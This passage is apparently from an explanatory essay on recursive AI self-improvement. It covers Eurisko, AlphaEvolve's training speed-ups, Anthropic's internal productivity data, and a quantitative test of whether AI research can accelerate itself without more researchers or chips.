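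Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, meaning general knowledge of where good solutions are likely to be, so it had to try changes more or less blindly. According to Hanson's *I Heart Cyc*, a post from the same debate, Lenat's own explanation was that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat concluded that researchers overrated clever program design, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of everyday facts that people entered by hand. Hanson found this conclusion plausible and pointed out that it would make a sudden leap through better design less likely. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly everything in Cyc as fake knowledge, because the program would understand almost none of it if someone replaced the English names with random symbols.

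Neither explanation applies very well to present-day agents. Language models have learned a lot from text, including how programmers usually fix things, so they don't have to search blindly as Eurisko did. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors used that knowledge to improve their scaffolds. Eurisko is still good evidence that a program that can rewrite its own rules can run out of useful ways to do so, but we can infer little from it about how soon a system that knows much more would run out.

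### Code that trains the next model

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has improved code used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the better versions. One program it improved was a kernel, a small piece of code that runs a basic operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the multiplication and made the kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

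Working backwards gives the share of training time that the kernel took up:

*p* = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.05

Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have cut training time by only about 5 per cent. Some kernels also have little room to improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that a kernel already running at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double in speed. If that kernel took up a twentieth of training time, doubling its speed would make training 2.6 per cent faster.

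AlphaEvolve is as close to Yudkowsky's loop as anything in commercial use, since it works on code that helps produce its successor. But training Gemini 1 per cent faster mostly makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, and doesn't obviously make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next saving.

Small savings can still add up. Google Cloud reports that a better job-scheduling method, also found by AlphaEvolve, recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. A hundred separate cuts of 1 per cent in training time would make training about 2.7 times faster. If progress depends on thousands of small insights, as Hanson argued, an agent that searches for them continuously could be very useful. DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve cuts the time to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

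Those days don't include all the human work. People also have to state the problem and supply a first program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. One large run produced and tested about 2,500 designs. To reach that scale, the researchers typically built a test environment, did a small run and checked the results on measures that AlphaEvolve hadn't been optimising. They then worked out why those results were worse, started a larger run and fixed the parts of the system that slowed it down. In the formula, *s* is very high for the automatic search, but much of the researchers'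 time falls outside *p*.

### Faster work inside Anthropic

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

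Claude has clearly become much better at this task. But the multiples measure how fast the code runs, not how fast research goes, and they depend on how slow the original code was. Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Even if one part of AI research became 52 times faster instead of 3 times faster, the overall effect would depend on that part's share of the work. Research as a whole would go from 1.07 to 1.11 times its original speed if the share were a tenth, and from 2.1 to 4.6 times if it were four fifths.

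Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't always better code.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. A fourfold speed-up requires *p* to be at least 0.75, because even removing three quarters of a job makes it only four times faster. So if the respondents were right, AI had taken over at least three quarters of the work on their projects. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much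 AI helps them.

The work that AI doesn't speed up then limits the overall speed. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck now that engineers produce so much more code. If reviewing took a fifth of the original effort and everything else became instant, work could go at most five times faster. Claude can do some of the reviewing, and Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This would help, but a company that stopped human review would have to accept the incidents caused by bugs Claude missed.

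Choosing what to work on is harder to delegate to AI. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a research problem, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

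Anthropic also studied 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point, asked what they would do next, and had another copy of Claude compare their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was rated better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. They seem to be getting better at catching mistakes, but they can't yet replace a researcher who is doing well.

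### Faster software on the same chips

The most ambitious case for a feedback loop assumes that AI takes over all of this work. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems could then improve very quickly without new chips, because better software lets the same chips do more.

Suppose an AI company makes its software twice as efficient, so its chips can do twice as much AI research. Progress speeds up if doubling the research effort leads to more than one further doubling of efficiency, and slows down if it leads to less than one. Davidson and Houlden call this return *r* in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and it plays roughly the same role as *k*. Their model also includes how close software already is to its limits, and how much less each extra researcher contributes when many work in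 parallel. Eth and Davidson think past progress in algorithms suggests the return could be high enough for a runaway loop.

They consider two obstacles to faster improvement. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often requires expensive experiments. They respond that better algorithms can also make training and experiments cheaper, so these delays may shrink as the software improves.

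A better tool speeds up the next improvement only if researchers can learn enough from the computing power they have. Even a thousand AI researchers working without rest would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the rest.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts a possible figure on the problem. According to an automatic summary posted in its comments, if computing power accounts for about two thirds of what drives research output, the return to extra researchers falls about threefold, to below 1. Doubling the researchers and keeping the chips the same would then raise research output by only

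2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26

or 26 per cent. Nobody knows how far researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt they cite to measure it as inconclusive. A direct test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and see how much they discovered, but it would be expensive.

Some algorithms may also be of little use without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme formula in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* to 1,000 adds nothing more until *T* rises too. They also suggest that the pattern may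 exist because researchers kept getting more chips and so looked for algorithms suited to large models. If so, a company that ran short of chips might start finding other kinds of improvement.

### Putting a number on the loop

Cunningham and colleagues combined these effects into a rough test of whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research organisation Epoch AI, and multiply three numbers:

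1. The return to research effort. Effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so they take this as 1.
2. The extra research effort that a company gets from a model one point better on the index. They call this the hardest number to measure.
3. The effect of more efficient algorithms on the index. The score rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72, the number *e*.

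The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

1 × (extra research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

One point on the index would therefore have to bring about 15 per cent more research effort. To estimate what it brings now, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies hadn't yet shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point:

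4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be strengthening. In their model, if the feedback falls short of the threshold, a fixed number of people would continue to make discoveries, but the rate of growth would decline.

The estimate is probably too high for today's AI. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to about 2 to 4 per cent per point. Research also needs chips, so making staff four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research.

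But the threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. If research effort grows at the same rate, using the higher estimate lowers the threshold from the 9 per cent they calculate to about 7 per cent. If effort has also been growing faster than they assume, the threshold rises again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort may be growing faster.

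An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would be 9 per cent per point, but the recent figure would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. No published data rule this out. The result is therefore useful mainly because it shows what companies should measure, and it is only weak evidence that the threshold is still far away.

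The loop might also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that training depends on two kinds of algorithm and that AI can improve only one. If each accounts for half the cost, making one free doubles overall efficiency, but the other then limits further gains. This is the partial speed-up formula with *p* at 0.5. They call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, which would favour making code run faster over inventing new model designs.

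### An economy of tools

So far the loop has run inside one company, which makes its own tools and keeps the gains. Most companies depend on other people's tools, which is one reason Yudkowsky thought Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead. If a company creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent better at creating it adds half a per cent to the total.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes a position that applies the same reasoning to AI. He attributes it roughly to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it. On this view, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, so for some time the world economy would do more to improve AI than any AI did to improve itself. AI would still speed up growth, but gradually and across the whole economy, because no system could improve most of what it depends on.

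Yudkowsky again replies that an AI, unlike people, could put its gains into its own hardware and software. Present-day agents can do this only in part. They can rewrite their scaffolds and help train new models, but they rely on people to supply chips, electricity and data.

The wider economy can also strengthen the loop. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let better AI earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. They left these effects out of their rough test partly because the effects are slower. A company can also do more of this work itself. Google designs AI chips as well as models, and AlphaEvolve found more efficient circuits for the next generation of those chips. An agent can start using a search tool within a minute of rewriting it, but a better circuit is no use until the chip is made and installed in a data centre.
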